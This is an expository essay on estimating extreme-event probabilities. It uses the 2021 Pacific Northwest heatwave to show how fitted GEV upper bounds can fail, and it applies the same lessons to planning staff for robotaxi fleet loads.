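Climate simulations offer much longer records than weather stations. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used 50 simulated histories of 1850 to 2020, totaling 8,550 years. They removed the warming trend and looked for places, in the Pacific Northwest and elsewhere, where daily temperatures had a similarly lopsided distribution. The simulations very rarely produced heat as unusual as that of 2021. For the most extreme stations, only about 6% of the matching places had a hotter day in the 8,550 years, a rate of roughly once in 100,000 years.

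The researchers also used the simulations to test the GEV method. They chose 351 places that had at least one very extreme hot day and found each place's hottest day across all 50 histories. In most cases they fitted a GEV to the 71 years before that day, as an analyst in 2020 would have done. The fit passed a standard test in 350 of the 351 places. In 64% of the places, the model gave zero probability to a day as hot as the one that followed.

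The same simulated climate produced both the 71 years and the extreme day, so a fitted ceiling can fail without any change in the underlying process. McKinnon and Simpson suggest that 71 years may be too few and that a single summer may be too short a block. The 64% is not a general failure rate, though, because the researchers deliberately chose the hottest day in thousands of years, and most 71-year records would not be immediately followed by such a day.

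### Bad luck or an unusual combination of causes

On one reading, 2021 was an unlucky draw from the same distribution as earlier summers, and the ceiling was a bad estimate. Such a heatwave would be very unlikely in any one place, but there are many places where one could happen. Philip and colleagues estimate that about 60 heatwaves of this extent would fit on the Earth's land. If each area has a 1,000-year return period, one of them should have such a heatwave about every 15 years.

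The heatwave required more bad luck under the estimate from the simulations. McKinnon and Simpson count about 156,000 separate weather events worldwide in the past 100 years. Their 100,000-year figure covers only one month of each year, so it corresponds to about one weather event in 440,000. If all regions and seasons had equally long tails, the chance of at least one such event in a century would be about 30%, which is compatible with bad luck. Lucarini (2023) reached a similar view from other long simulations, in which the heatwave was an unlikely but possible result of natural variability.

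The other reading is that several causes combined in a way the earlier record did not represent. A large area of high pressure stayed over the region and kept the skies clear. A few days earlier, a band of moist air crossing the Pacific had released heat as its water vapour condensed. Much of Washington and Oregon was in severe drought, so little heat went into evaporating water from the soil. Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues think the combination was very rare and perhaps unique.

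Philip and colleagues found no single cause exceptional enough to explain the heat. The circulation pattern was fairly typical of hot summer weather, and the preceding months were dry but not extremely so. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that found similar factors in earlier heatwaves. Several of these factors were exceptionally strong in 2021, and the event has no close modern counterpart.

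The two readings overlap, because an unlucky draw can be a rare coincidence of familiar causes. They differ if the causes amplify one another. Dry soil, for example, can make a heatwave hotter, which dries the soil further. The tail could then follow a different curve above some temperature, and data from ordinary summers would contain almost no information about that curve. Waymo's loads may have behaved this way during the San Francisco blackout, when requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

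McKinnon and Simpson's experiment makes the first reading more plausible because it shows that an event can exceed an estimated upper bound without a new cause. But it can't rule out the second, since a simulation may also miss an interaction between causes. McKinnon and Simpson consider bad luck the most likely explanation unless similar events become more common than their estimates imply.

The choice of region also matters. In *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, Malinina and Gillett (2024) criticise earlier studies for using arbitrarily chosen rectangles as their regions.

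### The dispute over extrapolation

Hydrologists were arguing about long extrapolations well before 2021. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* (2000), Vít Klemeš argued that 50 years of increasingly elaborate mathematics had not improved estimates of very rare floods. He thought the fitted models were no more valid, and quite possibly less valid, than the curves engineers had once extended by eye. Ordinary floods largely determine the shape of a fitted curve, but they may have little to do with what causes a catastrophic flood.

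The heatwave supports much of this criticism. The shape parameter of −0.4 was estimated from 71 yearly maxima, most of them unremarkable, and the model's close fit to them was falsely reassuring. Estimates of the return period ranged from 1,000 years to 100,000 years to infinity, depending on the method.

Coles's main defence of extrapolation is that people need the answer. Engineers who design a sea wall without fitting a model still have to extrapolate, but they do it by judgement or habit and have no estimate of the error. The defence is strongest when the analyst states the uncertainty and uses knowledge of the physical causes.

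Both safeguards have limits in this case. The stated uncertainty of 1.3 °C covered only the error in estimating the parameters of one chosen model. A more useful statement would have included results for other shapes, other models and data from neighbouring stations. Physical knowledge helped Zhang and colleagues, but McKinnon and Simpson's simulations also relied on physics and made the event look extremely rare. Atmospheric theory can also give an upper limit on temperature. Risser notes that such limits generally assume idealised conditions that may rarely occur, so they are safer than a fitted ceiling but often too high to be useful.

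The simple fit gave the Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999 a return period of 18 million years, which supports Klemeš. The statisticians can point to the better figures from more sophisticated models, although it is easier to find a good model after the disaster, when people know what the model must allow for.

The objection is stronger against calling a temperature impossible than against estimating a 100-year level. An analyst can defend a 100-year estimate from 71 years of data if it has a wide interval, but no record of that length can show that a temperature is impossible. If the 71 years are independent and comparable, and none had a higher value, the rule of three shows only that the yearly chance of one is below about 4%, with 95% confidence.

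### A fitted maximum below the fleet size

Suppose a company with 3,000 robotaxis gets one of the fits used earlier to illustrate return levels, with a scale of 5, a shape of −0.2 and a ceiling of 65 waiting instances. A manager might hire enough staff for 65 and assume that will always be enough.

The ceiling of 65 comes from how the recorded loads thin out towards the top, not from anything that would prevent a load of 66. The load cannot exceed the fleet size of 3,000 or any enforced limit on the number of running instances. Unless the company can name a similar mechanism that would hold the load to 65, it should assume that the load can go higher.

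The load could also exceed its ceiling by much more than the temperature did. The heatwave exceeded its ceiling by 4.2 °C, about three times the scale in the illustration above. If a software fault stopped 900 cars, the load would exceed its ceiling by 167 times the scale.

A simple precaution is to set a negative shape parameter to zero before calculating a bound. For the fleet, this raises the 1,000-year level from 59 to 75. In the temperature illustration, with a location of 32.0 °C and a scale of 1.4 °C, it would have changed the return period of the heatwave's 39.7 °C from infinite, meaning impossible, to about 250 years. The precaution does not protect against a load of 900, because that depends on a cause the record may not contain.

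The company will probably have to adjust its past loads for growth, much as climate scientists adjust for warming. The heatwave shows that an analyst can badly misjudge the ceiling even with a roughly correct trend. Pooling data from similar cities could make the estimate of the shape parameter more reliable, but one software fault can affect all the cities at once, so the model would need to allow for days when loads are high in many cities together, as Zhang and colleagues' last model does.

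When a load passes the ceiling, the next fit will automatically produce a higher ceiling. The company should keep the old bound and count the event as a failure of that bound, because otherwise its current model will always appear to agree with the whole record. It should also refit on a fixed schedule, because refitting only after bad days will introduce the same selection bias that complicated studies of the 2021 heatwave.

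Short-term warnings can partly make up for a poor long-term bound. Zhang and colleagues note that weather services predicted the extreme heat several days ahead, though Pasche and colleagues cite a study in which no model predicted its severity ten days before the peak. With a few days' notice, a robotaxi company could change its staff roster or keep some cars off the road. It might get that much notice of a storm or a public event, but not of a substation fire or a faulty update.
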